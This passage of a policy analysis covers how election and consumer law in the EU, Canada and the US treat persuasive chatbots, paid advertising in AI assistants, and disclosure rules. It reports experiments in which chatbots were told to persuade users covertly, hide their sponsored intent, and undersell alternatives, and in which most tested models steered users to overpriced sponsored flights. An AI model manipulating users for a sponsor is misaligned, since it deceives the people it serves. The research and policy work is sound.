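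The EU's definition of political advertising seems broad enough to include a partisan chatbot. It covers messages spread "by any means", and under the regulation's preamble, publishers include those who make advertising available "through an interface". Messages from a party's chatbot count unless they are purely private or commercial. If an outside group is behind the chatbot, its messages must be designed to influence the vote, and an instruction to argue for one candidate would be strong evidence of that. No court appears to have tested this reading, and the resulting duties depend on who runs the chatbot.

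If a party pays a company to run a chatbot on a website, the company is providing a political advertising service, so it should label the chatbot and publish a notice with the amount it received. The same would probably apply if the chatbot texted voters, because the preamble exempts ordinary electronic messages only where no political advertising service is involved.

It is less clear what the company would have to put in the repository. The regulation defines a political advertisement as "an instance of political advertising", which could mean either the whole chatbot or each reply. If it means the whole chatbot, one notice would be enough, but the repository might contain none of the chatbot's replies. If it means each reply, the company would have to upload every one within 72 hours, and splitting a flat fee among thousands of replies would give each a meaningless price. A sensible regulator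 would probably choose the first reading and ask for more information about the chatbot's instructions. The list of required details does not include instructions, but the Commission can add to it.

If the party's own staff build the chatbot, their work falls under the in-house rule, so the party does not have to publish a notice or report any spending. The targeting rules might still apply if the chatbot uses personal data to choose whom to address. The company that supplies the AI model could argue that it provides only computer services. A regulator could reply that the model writes every answer and so directly influences the content. If the regulator won, the supplier might have to keep records of its fee and pass them on, but it is unclear who would then count as the publisher.

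A party could also set up a separate company to run the chatbot and describe the payments as something else. The preamble addresses this by applying the duties to whoever provides the service "in substance". But that does not help when the party really does the work itself, which AI makes much easier for a small staff.

A company that runs a general-purpose chatbot could favour one party without anyone paying it to. If it did so deliberately, the chatbot's messages might meet the definition of political advertising, since they would be designed to influence voters. But the company would be acting on its own behalf, so the in-house rule would again exempt it from publishing a notice. If the bias were accidental, the messages would not be designed to influence voters, so the regulation would cover them only if they came from or on behalf of a political actor.

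## Canada's election law and a proposal to cover chatbots

In Canadian federal elections, an online message counts as advertising only if the sponsor paid, or would normally have paid, to place it. A chatbot on a party's own website therefore needs no notice identifying its sponsor, although the party must report what it spent on the chatbot for the campaign. Hause Lin, who led the 2025 persuasion experiment with Canadian voters, has proposed closing this gap mostly through existing law.

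### Spending limits and regulated periods

Canada caps what parties and candidates may spend on elections, which the United States cannot do after *Buckley*. A party that leaves a cost out of its report therefore gains room under the cap as well. Elections Canada, the independent agency that administers the law, explains the rules in its *Political Financing Handbook for Registered Parties and Chief Agents* (2025), an edition it has since replaced.

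The main cap applies during the election period, which runs from the day the election is called until the polls close. For each registered voter in the districts it contests, a party may spend C$0.735 adjusted for inflation, or about C$1.07 at 2019 prices. The cap covers most campaign costs, including offices, staff and websites.

A second cap applies during the pre-election period, which begins on June 30 in the year of a scheduled election. It covers only a party's advertising and was $2,046,800 in 2019. An election called early, like the one in April 2025, has no pre-election period.

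In both periods, an advertisement must carry a disclaimer called an authorisation statement, such as "Authorized by a registered agent of the XYZ Party of Canada".

### The placement-cost test

The placement-cost test comes from Elections Canada's guidance and applies only online. It excludes free social media posts, emails, text messages and anything on a party's own website. A paid influencer's post counts because the party is buying access to the influencer's followers.

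A party must still report the cost of designing, developing and distributing any online message it uses during the election period, whether or not the message is advertising. For example, a party that sends mass texts must count the cost towards its spending cap, but the law does not require the texts to identify the sender. A party could therefore run a texting chatbot like the one in Wisconsin without naming itself, although Elections Canada recommends that senders identify themselves.

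The exclusion matters more in the pre-election period, when the cap covers only advertising. A party could run a chatbot on its own website all summer without any of the cost counting toward the cap.

### The registry and Google's withdrawal

Since June 30, 2019, large online platforms that sell political advertisements have had to publish a registry of them, as the law firm Blakes explained in *Canada's New Registry Requirements for Online Political Ads Take Effect June 2019* (2019). Under the *Canada Elections Act* (2000), the duty applies to platforms with at least 3 million visits a month from Canada if they are in English, 1 million if they are in French, and 100,000 if they are in another language.

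The registry must include a copy of each advertisement and the name of the agent who authorised it. It does not have to include the price or the audience, though some platforms add these voluntarily. Entries stay public until two years after the election, and the platform must keep the information for another five years.

Google and YouTube declined election advertisements in Canada in 2019, while Facebook built a registry for them, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. Google therefore had none to record, and campaigns lost a major place to advertise, as they later did in the EU.

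Facebook seems to have complied fairly well. In *Who Targets Me* (2024), The Dais, a Canadian policy institute, examined advertisements in participants' Facebook feeds and found that all those from registered political entities were in the registry. But the participants saw only some of the advertisements on Facebook, and registered parties are the easiest sponsors to recognise.

### Lin's proposal

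Lin's *Governing AI Persuasion* (2026), a policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila, proposes five main changes:

1. Elections Canada would treat a chatbot as advertising when the sponsor pays someone else to put it in front of people. The sponsor might pay a website to host the chatbot, a platform to promote it, or a distributor for each conversation.

2. Parties and candidates would list chatbot costs separately in their returns, the Canadian term for spending reports. The categories would include development, service fees, charges for using an AI model, and human oversight.

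3. They would count the cost of building a chatbot before the campaign if they used it during the campaign. The full cost would count if they paid to distribute it. For a chatbot on their own website, they could instead report the value of an equivalent system, plus running costs for the election period.

4. During regulated periods, sponsors would keep a written instruction set and show it to officials on request. It would state what the chatbot may promote or oppose, which claims and topics are off limits, and when it should refer a matter to a human.

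5. Partisan chatbots would tell users, all year round, that they are talking to an AI and who sponsors it.

The first three changes need only new guidance, because the placement-cost test is Elections Canada's own interpretation. But guidance does not replace the Act, so a party could dispute it, and Lin asks Elections Canada only to encourage separate listing. The instruction set and the notices need legislation.

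Lin also wants Parliament to presume that any chatbot is partisan if a party, candidate or regulated outside group runs it during the regulated periods. News organisations, academic researchers and individual voters using AI non-commercially would be exempt.

### One chatbot on two websites

Suppose a party pays a contractor $120,000 in the spring to build a chatbot. During a 40-day election period that autumn, the party runs the chatbot on its own website and pays a weather site $50,000 to embed it. The party also spends $10,000 on computing and $15,000 on staff to monitor the conversations. Renting a comparable chatbot for 40 days would cost $20,000. These figures are invented.

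| Item | Reported now | Reported under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Building the chatbot | $20,000 to $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Computing | $10,000, probably with other web costs | $10,000, listed separately |
| Monitoring by staff | $15,000, probably with other pay | $15,000, listed separately |
| Fee to the weather site | $50,000 | $50,000, listed as chatbot distribution |
| Total | $95,000 to $195,000 | $195,000 |

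The first row gives a range because Elections Canada has different rules for advertisements and software. A party must count the full cost of producing an advertisement, even if it paid before the campaign. But if the party also uses the chatbot between elections, for example to answer members' questions, it could argue that it only has to report the rental price. Lin's guidance would support the higher figure because the party paid for distribution, but the brief does not discuss a chatbot that a party uses both on its own site and through a paid channel.

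The embedded chatbot probably already needs an authorisation statement, since the party paid to place it. But the handbook gives an example in which paid web banners are advertising and the free YouTube video they link to is not. The party could argue that, likewise, only the button on the weather site is an advertisement, not the conversation it opens. Lin's guidance would rule out that argument. On the party's own website, the chatbot would not need a statement until Parliament passed the notice rule.

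Separate entries would also help readers judge the scale of the campaign. At the generation cost calculated earlier, about 10 Canadian cents per conversation, $10,000 spent on computing would pay for roughly 100,000 conversations. Readers would still not learn what the chatbot told people, because only officials could ask for the instruction set.

### Shared, donated and free software

Parties can report much less for software than they spent on it. In one of Elections Canada's examples, a party spent $2 million developing a voter database and reports $30,000, the price of renting something similar for the election period. This is reasonable for a tool the party uses for years. It works less well for a chatbot trained to persuade, because there may be nothing comparable to rent, and the party could compare it to a much simpler product.

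The *Canada Elections Act* sets the valuation rule for such long-term assets, so Elections Canada could not remove it with new guidance. But the agency could explain what makes two chatbots equivalent.

When candidates share software, each reports only a small share of its cost. In another example from the handbook, a supplier charges a party $100,000 to give its 338 candidates access to a database, and each candidate reports $296. If the software were a chatbot, someone reading one candidate's return would see only a $296 expense for a system that could talk to every voter in the district.

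The rules on donations are stricter. A company may not contribute to a party, so it could not give the party a custom chatbot or a special discount. An individual may give a party up to $1,775 in 2026, a limit that the Act raises by $25 a year. Donated software counts at its commercial value. But Elections Canada does not count video footage that any party could obtain for free, and it would presumably treat a freely available AI model the same way.

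Using volunteers could reduce the chatbot's reported cost to almost nothing. A party does not have to report unpaid work that people do outside their working hours, unless they are self-employed and normally charge for it. An engineer employed by a technology company could therefore build the chatbot at weekends at no reportable cost, while a freelance developer could not. According to a legal guide on Mondaq, Elections Canada also excludes the use of a volunteer's personal computer, which might be enough to run a small open model.

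This exemption is worthwhile because few people would help a campaign if the party had to put a price on every evening they volunteered. But it means that a rule for AI should not depend only on cost. Lin's notice and instruction set would cover the volunteer's chatbot because they depend on the chatbot's purpose.

Canadian law uses the term "third parties" for outside groups and individuals that campaign. They must register once they spend $500 on regulated activities, according to another guide on Mondaq. That amount would pay for 5,000 chatbot conversations at 10 cents each. A chatbot on such a group's own website is not advertising, but Lin argues that it works like a canvasser, and canvassing already counts as a regulated activity for these groups. Elections Canada could adopt that interpretation without broadening the meaning of placement cost.

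### Foreign sponsors

Foreigners may not spend money to directly promote or oppose a Canadian party or candidate, and since June 2026 this ban has applied all year. They may still express an opinion. Someone abroad who ran an open model on a home computer would spend almost nothing and could claim to be only expressing an opinion. The larger problem is finding that person. A notice rule would not help much, because people breaking the ban are unlikely to identify themselves.

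A related rule may be too broad. It bars third parties from using property or services from a "foreign entity" to campaign, and the Government of Canada currently defines that term to include companies organised abroad that do no business in Canada. Read literally, the rule could stop a Canadian charity from using a free AI model that such a company had released to everyone. A court would probably reject that reading, since it would also cover much ordinary free software, but a sentence of guidance would settle the matter sooner.

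### Computing fees as placement costs

Lin suggests in passing that the fee for computing each conversation is like a placement cost, because the sponsor pays for every message. This is the weakest part of the proposal. A computing fee is a generation cost, since it does not buy access to an audience. Elections Canada already excludes website maintenance costs, and it excludes text messages even though senders usually pay for each one.

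Treating computing fees as placement would also be odd, because a party would be advertising if it paid an AI company for each conversation but not if it ran the same model on its own machines. The rest of the proposal doesn't depend on this suggestion, which also conflicts with a later passage in the brief that accepts that a chatbot on a sponsor's own website generally isn't advertising without paid placement.

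### Between elections

Outside the regulated periods, a party can run a chatbot without an authorisation statement or a spending cap. Persuasion fades, so a conversation a year before an election probably has little effect on the vote. But when an election is called early, the month before the campaign can be unregulated, which is a good reason for a year-round rule.

Lin's year-round rule would require only a notice, so voters would learn who was behind the chatbot but not what it cost. A notice requirement should be easier to defend in court than a spending limit. Canadian courts have upheld spending limits that promote fair elections, but the Supreme Court of Canada struck down Ontario's limits on third-party advertising. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think that ruling could matter in a future challenge to the federal Act.

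When no election is near, it can be hard to decide which chatbots are partisan. A party's chatbot is easy to classify, but a charity's chatbot that criticises the government's climate policy is much harder, and Lin does not define the boundary.

### What Parliament changed in 2026

Elections Canada does not appear to have publicly replied to the brief. Its head, the Chief Electoral Officer, had already recommended in 2024 that all AI-generated election messages carry a label during regulated periods, whether or not anyone paid to place them. Lin's notice rule builds on that recommendation.

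Parliament amended the election law in June 2026 without adopting the proposal to cover chatbots. The *Strong and Free Elections Act* (2026) bans deceptive deepfakes of candidates and tightens the rules on foreign influence and third-party funding. It does not mention chatbots or AI notices, and it does not change the ad registry or the placement-cost test.

Two of its changes would still help enforce a chatbot rule. The maximum administrative penalty for an organisation rose from $5,000 to $100,000, according to the Government of Canada's summary. The Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, can now demand documents without first going to court when investigating a suspected violation. The Commissioner could therefore demand a chatbot's instructions if a party seemed to have hidden the chatbot's cost, but the party has no specific duty to write instructions or keep them.

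Chris Tenove, a political scientist and assistant director of the Centre for the Study of Democratic Institutions, told a parliamentary committee in May that labelling all synthetic content was "not essential at this time", because enforcement would be difficult and the main problem was misleading content. The centre published his testimony. Another speaker, in a transcript on openparliament.ca, favoured more disclosure but pointed out that most software now has AI built in.

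These are good objections to labelling every leaflet edited with AI, but they are much weaker against Lin's rule, because a sponsor knows when it has offered voters a chatbot, and an official can open the chatbot to check for the notice.

Tenove also urged Parliament to require chatbot companies to report all political advertising spending, and noted that OpenAI had begun showing advertisements in ChatGPT in some countries. The new law does not require this. If a company sold Canadian parties advertising space in a chatbot with enough visits, the existing registry rule would probably apply. The public would then see the advertisement and who authorised it, but the company would not have to publish the price.

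## Paid persuasion of chatbot users and the effect of telling them

Companies can buy advertising in several of the largest chatbots. US and EU law generally do not require them to report what they spend on persuading users to buy things, and rely on labels instead. In experiments, telling people they were talking to an AI did not make them harder to persuade, but telling them what the chatbot had been instructed to do cut its persuasive effect roughly in half.

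### How money reaches an answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which running shoes suit a beginner. A shoe company could buy a labelled advertisement below the answer. It could pay for a recommendation in the answer, for example through a commission on each sale. Or it could pay the chatbot's operator to instruct the model to favour its shoes. A shop that runs its own chatbot can give the same instruction for free.

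Labelled advertisements are the best documented form of paid persuasion of chatbot users. OpenAI began testing them in ChatGPT in February 2026, and they appear below answers for users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. By the end of August they were earning $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that there were 20,000 advertisers at that time, which would mean an average of $50,000 a year each. By October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

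Each ChatGPT advertisement names the advertiser. An "About this ad" panel also shows users who paid for the advertisement and why they are seeing it, according to *ChatGPT ads are live* (2026), a guide from the advertising technology company Adthena. Neither the advertisement nor the panel appears to give the price.

OpenAI chooses an advertisement by using a language model to work out what the user wants over several messages and then running an auction (Osmundson, 2026, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*). Advertisers get totals such as views and clicks. They cannot see the queries that their advertisements matched, and OpenAI has no plans to show them reports on individual prompts (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads*). This protects users' privacy, but it means that a shoe company could report what it spent, while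 only OpenAI could report which kinds of conversation the company paid to appear in.

Outside researchers have had to collect the advertisements themselves. Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and held more than 127,000 conversations, which produced 3,602 advertisements from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts simulating poorer users were more likely to get advertisements. Each additional $1,000 of median household income lowered the odds by about 2%, so an additional $50,000 would lower the odds by almost two-thirds if that rate held across the whole range. The researchers could not explain the pattern and did not conclude that OpenAI targets poorer people.

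The audit also found that the advertisements were clearly separated from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" the answers. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that users have no way to check this. The audit doesn't settle the matter, because an answer could favour an advertiser even if the advertisement sat in a separate box. One test would be to ask the same questions from accounts with and without advertising, though paying users may also get a different model, which could change the answers too.

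Other large chatbots take different approaches. The table draws on *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026), a comparison of company documents from May, and on later news.

| Service | Advertising in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled advertisements below answers on the free and cheapest paid plans |
| Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews | Labelled advertisements around or within AI search results |
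| Google's Gemini app | In development |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements in Copilot's search and answers |
| Meta AI | Conversations may affect which advertisements people see across Meta's services |
| Claude | None, and Anthropic has promised to keep it that way |

Google and Meta keep public archives of advertisements, but these generally leave out the price unless the advertisement is political. OpenAI does not appear to offer a comparable archive.

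Company policies on advertising can change quickly. In January 2026 Google said it had no current plans for advertisements in the Gemini app (Fortune, 2026). By December it was hiring an engineering director to develop advertisements for the app based on context from several messages in a chat (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). Google had already begun showing advertisements with follow-up questions in AI Mode in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). OpenAI changed its advertising rules four times between March and August and now accepts some health and finance advertisements (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*).

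### Payments that users may not see

The May comparison found no publicly documented system that auctions places inside the text of an answer. But advertising can reach an answer through the outside tools that AI agents use to search and shop. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined 101,363 servers that offer such tools and found evidence of advertising on only 579. Most of the advertising with a traceable origin came from the servers' own operators, who typically earn a commission through a link.

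The advertisements were rare, but only 9.3% of the 6,499 that Pouryousef and colleagues examined carried an explicit sponsored label. Even when an advertisement is properly labelled, the label goes to the AI model, which may leave it out of the answer the user reads. The researchers did not measure how often that happens.

Business partnerships are even harder to classify. In December 2025 some ChatGPT users complained about what they took to be advertisements for the retailer Target. Gizmodo reported that these were not advertisements, although Target had recently announced a feature connecting ChatGPT users to its online store. In October 2026 Google let other companies connect their apps to Gemini and Search, but did not explain in its announcement what fees those companies pay or how it ranks their apps, according to *Google opens preview for third-party apps inside Search and Gemini*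 (Rijo, 2026). A company might gain as much from a high ranking as from an advertisement.

An operator can also tell the model what to recommend. Wu and colleagues tested 23 models and found that most would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the test with ten freely available models. These models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% of the time when users first asked for a neutral comparison table. Users are unlikely to ask for one unless they already suspect the chatbot.

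### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. It expects advertisers to make clear when something is an advertisement and, under its endorsement guides, to disclose payments the audience would not expect. A general-purpose chatbot that recommended shoes because the maker had paid would probably need to disclose the payment. The case for disclosure is weaker for a shoe shop's own chatbot, because customers expect a shop to promote its stock.

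Compliance with similar rules elsewhere has been poor. Creators disclosed that they earned a commission in only about 10% of the YouTube and Pinterest content that paid them one, according to a 2018 study cited in *Nürnberg NLP at ChildSafeAds 2026* (2026).

In the EU, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and give the main reasons the user is seeing it. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores users' information and spreads it to the public, so a chatbot company could argue that a private conversation falls outside the definition. EU consumer law also prohibits hiding that somebody paid for a place in search results.

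Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026, requires companies that provide chatbots to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It does not require the companies to say who is paying or what the chatbot is meant to achieve.

None of these rules requires the shoe company, the chatbot's operator or anyone else to report how much they spent. Advertisers have a reasonable case against requiring it. A shoe purchase is a private decision that the buyer can usually reverse, competitors would learn from published budgets, and a label gives the customer the information that matters when choosing. The argument about labels holds only if they work when the chatbot itself does the persuading.

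### An experiment with a bookseller's chatbot

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested commercial persuasion by chatbots on 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search engine, and the rest talked to a chatbot running one of five leading models.

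Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and the table shows the average for everyone in the group.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
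| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Choosing at random would have produced about 20%. Switching from a search engine to a chatbot made little difference by itself, and nearly all of the increase came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% reported noticing any.

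The share of participants choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 points lower with labels and an upfront warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The published margins of error are also compatible with a fall of up to about 12 points, so the experiment does not show that labels are useless. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labelled group about two weeks after the unlabelled one, so other differences between the groups may have affected the result.

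The labels may have helped so little because they marked the sponsored books but didn't alert users that the chatbots were underselling the others. The chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about the others, and often added doubts or warnings about the alternatives. Users were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations with more of these doubts. Effusive praise was almost universal and made no measurable difference.

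The participants had little at stake. After choosing a book, they could swap it for $1, and about two-thirds did, although the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40. People who had talked to a persuasive chatbot kept their books about as often as everyone else, which the researchers take as a sign of genuine conviction. The similar rates could equally mean that few participants cared much which book they got. Someone choosing a mortgage would probably be harder to sway.

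The results also provide little evidence about the advertisements now in ChatGPT, which appear separately from its answers. These advertisements are closer to the neutral listing, with which people chose sponsored books modestly more often than chance, but not clearly more often than with the search engine. The experiment is better evidence about what a retailer could do with its own shopping assistant.

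### What a notice changes

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of notice. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, chosen because people had proved relatively easy to persuade about them. The chatbot behaved identically for everyone, but participants saw one of three versions of the screen:

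- With no notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- With a prominent label and banner about AI, it rose by 13.1 points.
- With the same label plus the chatbot's actual instructions, it rose by 6.3 points.

The instructions revealed which side the chatbot would argue for, what methods it would use and that it had been told to hide its goal. This notice reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.8 points compared with the AI label alone, and the estimate was a reduction for all 60 policies. It also made people argue back more, find the campaign's methods less acceptable and favour stronger penalties against it.

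Participants learned almost nothing from the AI label. In every group, including the one without a label, 98% to 99% of participants correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI.

An earlier experiment suggests that an AI label would do little to reduce persuasion even among people who don't already know a message came from an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it and others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no author. Only 31% of the people without a label guessed that the message came from an AI, while nearly 95% of those with the AI label believed it. Yet the persuasive effect differed by only about 0.1 points between these two groups, compared with an average opinion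 shift of 9.7 points across all three groups.

Gallegos and colleagues chose little-discussed policies and described the AI as an expert, which may have made it more credible. They also found that older participants responded less to a message labelled as AI than to one labelled as human. Still, the two experiments support the same conclusion, although one used written messages and the other live conversations.

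Learning that an AI wrote something gives people little reason to doubt its argument, since an AI could be impartial or well informed. They have a reason to ask what it left out if they also learn that somebody instructed it to take one side. A nurse may know that her hospital's chatbot is an AI and still take its answer about union dues as neutral. If she also knew that management had instructed it to argue against the union, she might look for the union's answer too.

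The notice in the UK experiment was probably more alarming than most sponsors' notices would be. It told people that the chatbot had been instructed to conceal its goal, an instruction that an honest campaign would not have given, and this may account for much of the effect. Participants in all three groups also learned that the conversation came from a campaign promoting the policy, so the experiment can't show how people react to learning of a sponsor that had been completely hidden. The effect might also fade if people saw such notices every day.

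This may partly explain why the warning in the bookshop experiment helped less. The warning and labels removed only about 15% of the persuasive chatbot's effect, measured against the search engine, whereas the UK notice removed about half. The shoppers learned that the chatbot would promote some books, but they did not see its instructions. They may also have been less wary of a book recommendation than of a political argument. No experiment has yet separated these explanations.

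Users may also want to act on a notice within the conversation. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an earlier experiment with advertising inside chatbot replies, some participants tried to tell the chatbot to stop. AI agents also seem to respond to labels. Pouryousef and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which agents became less likely to choose a product marked as sponsored, although the effect was weaker when the agents were told they worked for a booking platform.

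Participants in these experiments were never told how much the sponsor had paid. The results support telling users about a chatbot's purpose, but they are not evidence that a figure in a spending report would make people more careful. Spending reports might be more useful for checking the notices users are given. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a notice of intent depends on what the sponsor admits, and they want such notices to be binding and open to audit. An investigator could use a contract or payment record to show that a supposedly neutral chatbot had a sponsor.

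### Drug companies' payments to doctors

Open Payments, a public US register, is the closest large precedent for reporting money that influences commercial advice. Makers of drugs and medical devices must report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals. Congress created the register in 2010, and the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services first published its data in 2014. Congress later extended it to cover payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and some other professionals.

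Each report lists the company, the recipient, any drug or device the payment concerned, and the payment's date, amount and purpose, such as a meal, a speaking fee or research. The law exempts payments under $10 unless they add up to more than $100 in a year, with both figures adjusted for inflation. For 2023, companies reported more than $12 billion in total, most of it for research.

The penalties are far stronger than those for anti-union consultants, whom the Department of Labor can't fine. A company that fails to report a payment faces a penalty of $1,000 to $10,000, up to $150,000 a year. For knowing failures, the penalty is $10,000 to $100,000 per payment, up to $1 million a year. These amounts rise with inflation. In 2020 the device maker Medtronic agreed to pay $1.11 million to settle claims that it had not properly reported payments benefiting a neurosurgeon, at whose restaurant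 it had held events.

A 2018 review by the health department's inspector general found that less than 1% of the records companies filed for 2015 lacked required information, although companies did not always name drugs and devices accurately or consistently. The review could not show how many payments companies had never reported. Doctors can inspect and dispute the entries about them before publication. This helps to correct mistakes, but doctors have little reason to report a missing payment.

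The register is also slow. Companies report each year's payments by the end of the following March, and the agency publishes them by the end of June, so a meal in January can stay off the public record for almost 18 months.

Researchers have used the data extensively. DeJong and colleagues, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2016), studied nearly 280,000 doctors and found that those who received a single meal promoting a drug, costing less than $20 on average, prescribed it more often than those who did not. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2021), and 30 found a link between payments and prescribing in every analysis.

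The payments probably caused some of the extra prescribing, because some of these studies found that prescribing rose after the payments began, or rose more with larger payments. The studies don't prove that the payments caused all of it, since companies have good reason to buy lunch for doctors who already like their products.

Patients have made much less use of the register. In a national survey by Pham-Kanter and colleagues around the time the register launched, 12% of adults knew that the information was public, and 5% knew whether their own doctor had received payments. A later study by Kanter and colleagues found that the register had made people more aware of such payments in general but no better informed about their own doctors. The same group found that disclosure lowered trust even in doctors who had taken no money.

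Journalists have often used the register more effectively. In 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times used it to show that José Baselga, the chief medical officer of a leading cancer hospital, had failed to disclose industry payments in many research articles. Baselga resigned within days of their report.

### What carries over to chatbots

Open Payments suggests that a reporting threshold can be very low without making a register unworkable. A low threshold matters for AI because an inexpensive instruction to a chatbot could influence many people, just as a $20 lunch may influence a doctor's prescriptions for months. The register also shows that a commercial report can tie each payment to a product, making it far more informative than a campaign's entry for "digital advertising".

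Some of the work of disclosure would be easier for chatbot companies than for drug companies, which deal with hundreds of thousands of doctors. A handful of companies run the most popular chatbots, and they already bill their advertisers. OpenAI could probably use its own accounts to list who paid, how much and for which product. Asking each of its 100,000 advertisers to file separately would burden many small businesses and produce less consistent data.

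The justification is weaker for chatbots, though. The government pays for many of the drugs that doctors prescribe, and patients often can't judge a prescription for themselves, but neither is usually true of a product like running shoes. The comparison is closer for a chatbot that recommends medicines or loans, where a bad choice can be harmful and the user may rely on its advice much as a patient relies on a doctor's.

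Open Payments also depends on one party giving something of value to another. A bookseller that tells its own chatbot to promote the most profitable books makes no such payment, and neither does a chatbot company that favours its own products. A register of payments would miss both, even if they persuaded more people than any paid advertisement.

Finally, researchers could link payments to prescribing because Medicare publishes data on what individual doctors prescribe. Nobody publishes comparable data on what chatbots recommend, and a chatbot's answers can differ between users. Without such data, a register could show that a shoe company had paid a chatbot's operator, but not whether the chatbot then recommended its shoes more often.

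## What a workable report on AI persuasion would require

A report on AI persuasion has to record both what a sponsor paid and how much it used its chatbot, because a sponsor that already has an audience can spend almost nothing to reach it. Adding a box for the number of conversations would be easier than writing a rule that sponsors can't evade and American courts will uphold.

### What triggers the report

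Spending is the most familiar trigger for disclosure. Sponsors already track it, and investigators can check it against bank records. But a spending trigger would miss many cheap campaigns. An employer's programmer can run an openly available model on a computer the company already owns, without generating an invoice. A manager with a $20 subscription to a general-purpose AI service can draft individual replies to hundreds of workers.

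The number of people reached is a better guide to a campaign's importance. A sponsor could stay under the limit by dividing its audience among several chatbots or subsidiaries, so the law would need to require adding up the audiences of everything one sponsor controls. Counting people also requires telling them apart, which is easy in an app with staff accounts but unreliable on a public website, where one person may visit from two devices.

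Counting conversations avoids that problem, and chatbot software can usually do it automatically. But an employer whose chatbot kept one thread open with each worker for a month could report a single conversation per worker. Counting a thread once for each day someone uses it would fix this. A count alone would also cover chatbots that aren't trying to persuade anyone, such as a help desk chatbot that answers 10,000 questions about parking.

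A reporting trigger based on purpose would exempt a help desk chatbot and cover a persuasive one however little it costs. The chatbot's instructions are good evidence of purpose, probably better than a consultant's memory of why he gave certain advice. But a sponsor could keep the instructions neutral and train the model on one-sided examples, or let it search only the employer's own leaflets. Investigators would therefore have to consider contracts, emails and training material too. A purpose test on its own would also cover a student who builds a chatbot to argue for a local candidate.

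The most workable rule would probably base reporting on a chatbot's purpose and the number of people it talks to. A sponsor would report once a chatbot meant to persuade people about an election had talked with 500 of them. The Senate's 2007 lobbying proposal used the same number, exempting appeals to fewer than 500 members of the public. Sponsors who spend more than the existing payment thresholds would still have to report under them. The number would have to be much lower for union votes, since 31 votes can decide the result at a clinic with 60 workers. Current labour law has no minimum, and there is little reason to create one for AI.

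### Who files

The sponsor knows what the chatbot is for and what it cost. Making the sponsor report would also cover chatbots built by regular staff, which labour law now largely exempts. But the sponsor has the most to hide, and if nobody else files, there is no other report to check its report against.

A consultant's report provides a second account, but an employer can avoid it by hiring the consultant as an employee or doing the work itself.

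AI providers are few, have the best records of how their models are used, and usually have no stake in the result. But a provider doesn't know why a customer wants a given answer, and to find the customers who use its model to persuade people, it would have to read the instructions of every business that uses the model. Facebook's record with undeclared political advertisements suggests that a provider would make many mistakes. For openly available models, there may be no provider to file a report, because the developer cannot see who is running them.

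When a sponsor uses an outside firm, both should report. The Washington Supreme Court's lead opinion defended overlapping reports by platforms and advertisers because they give the public "a means of fact-checking". The labour forms were meant to allow the same cross-checking, but officials long had trouble matching them. A shared reference number would solve most of that problem. The sponsor would file the full report, and any firm that ran the chatbot or wrote its instructions would file a short confirmation under the same number.

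A company that only supplied the model would not have to file a report, but would keep its usage records for investigators. If an employer's own staff ran a chatbot on an open model, only the employer would file, and the main check on its report would be screenshots from workers.

### What goes in it

| Field | Best argument for | Best argument against | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amounts and payees | Identifies the firms involved | Shows little about scale | Public |
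| People reached and conversations | Shows scale directly | The filer supplies the count | Public, with logs kept for checking |
| Model and supplier | Leads investigators to a second set of records | Tells most readers little | Public, in one line |
| Instructions | Show which side the chatbot takes and how | Reveal strategy and may change daily | Purpose public, full text on request |
| Sample conversations | Show what people heard | Expose what workers or voters said | On request, with names removed |

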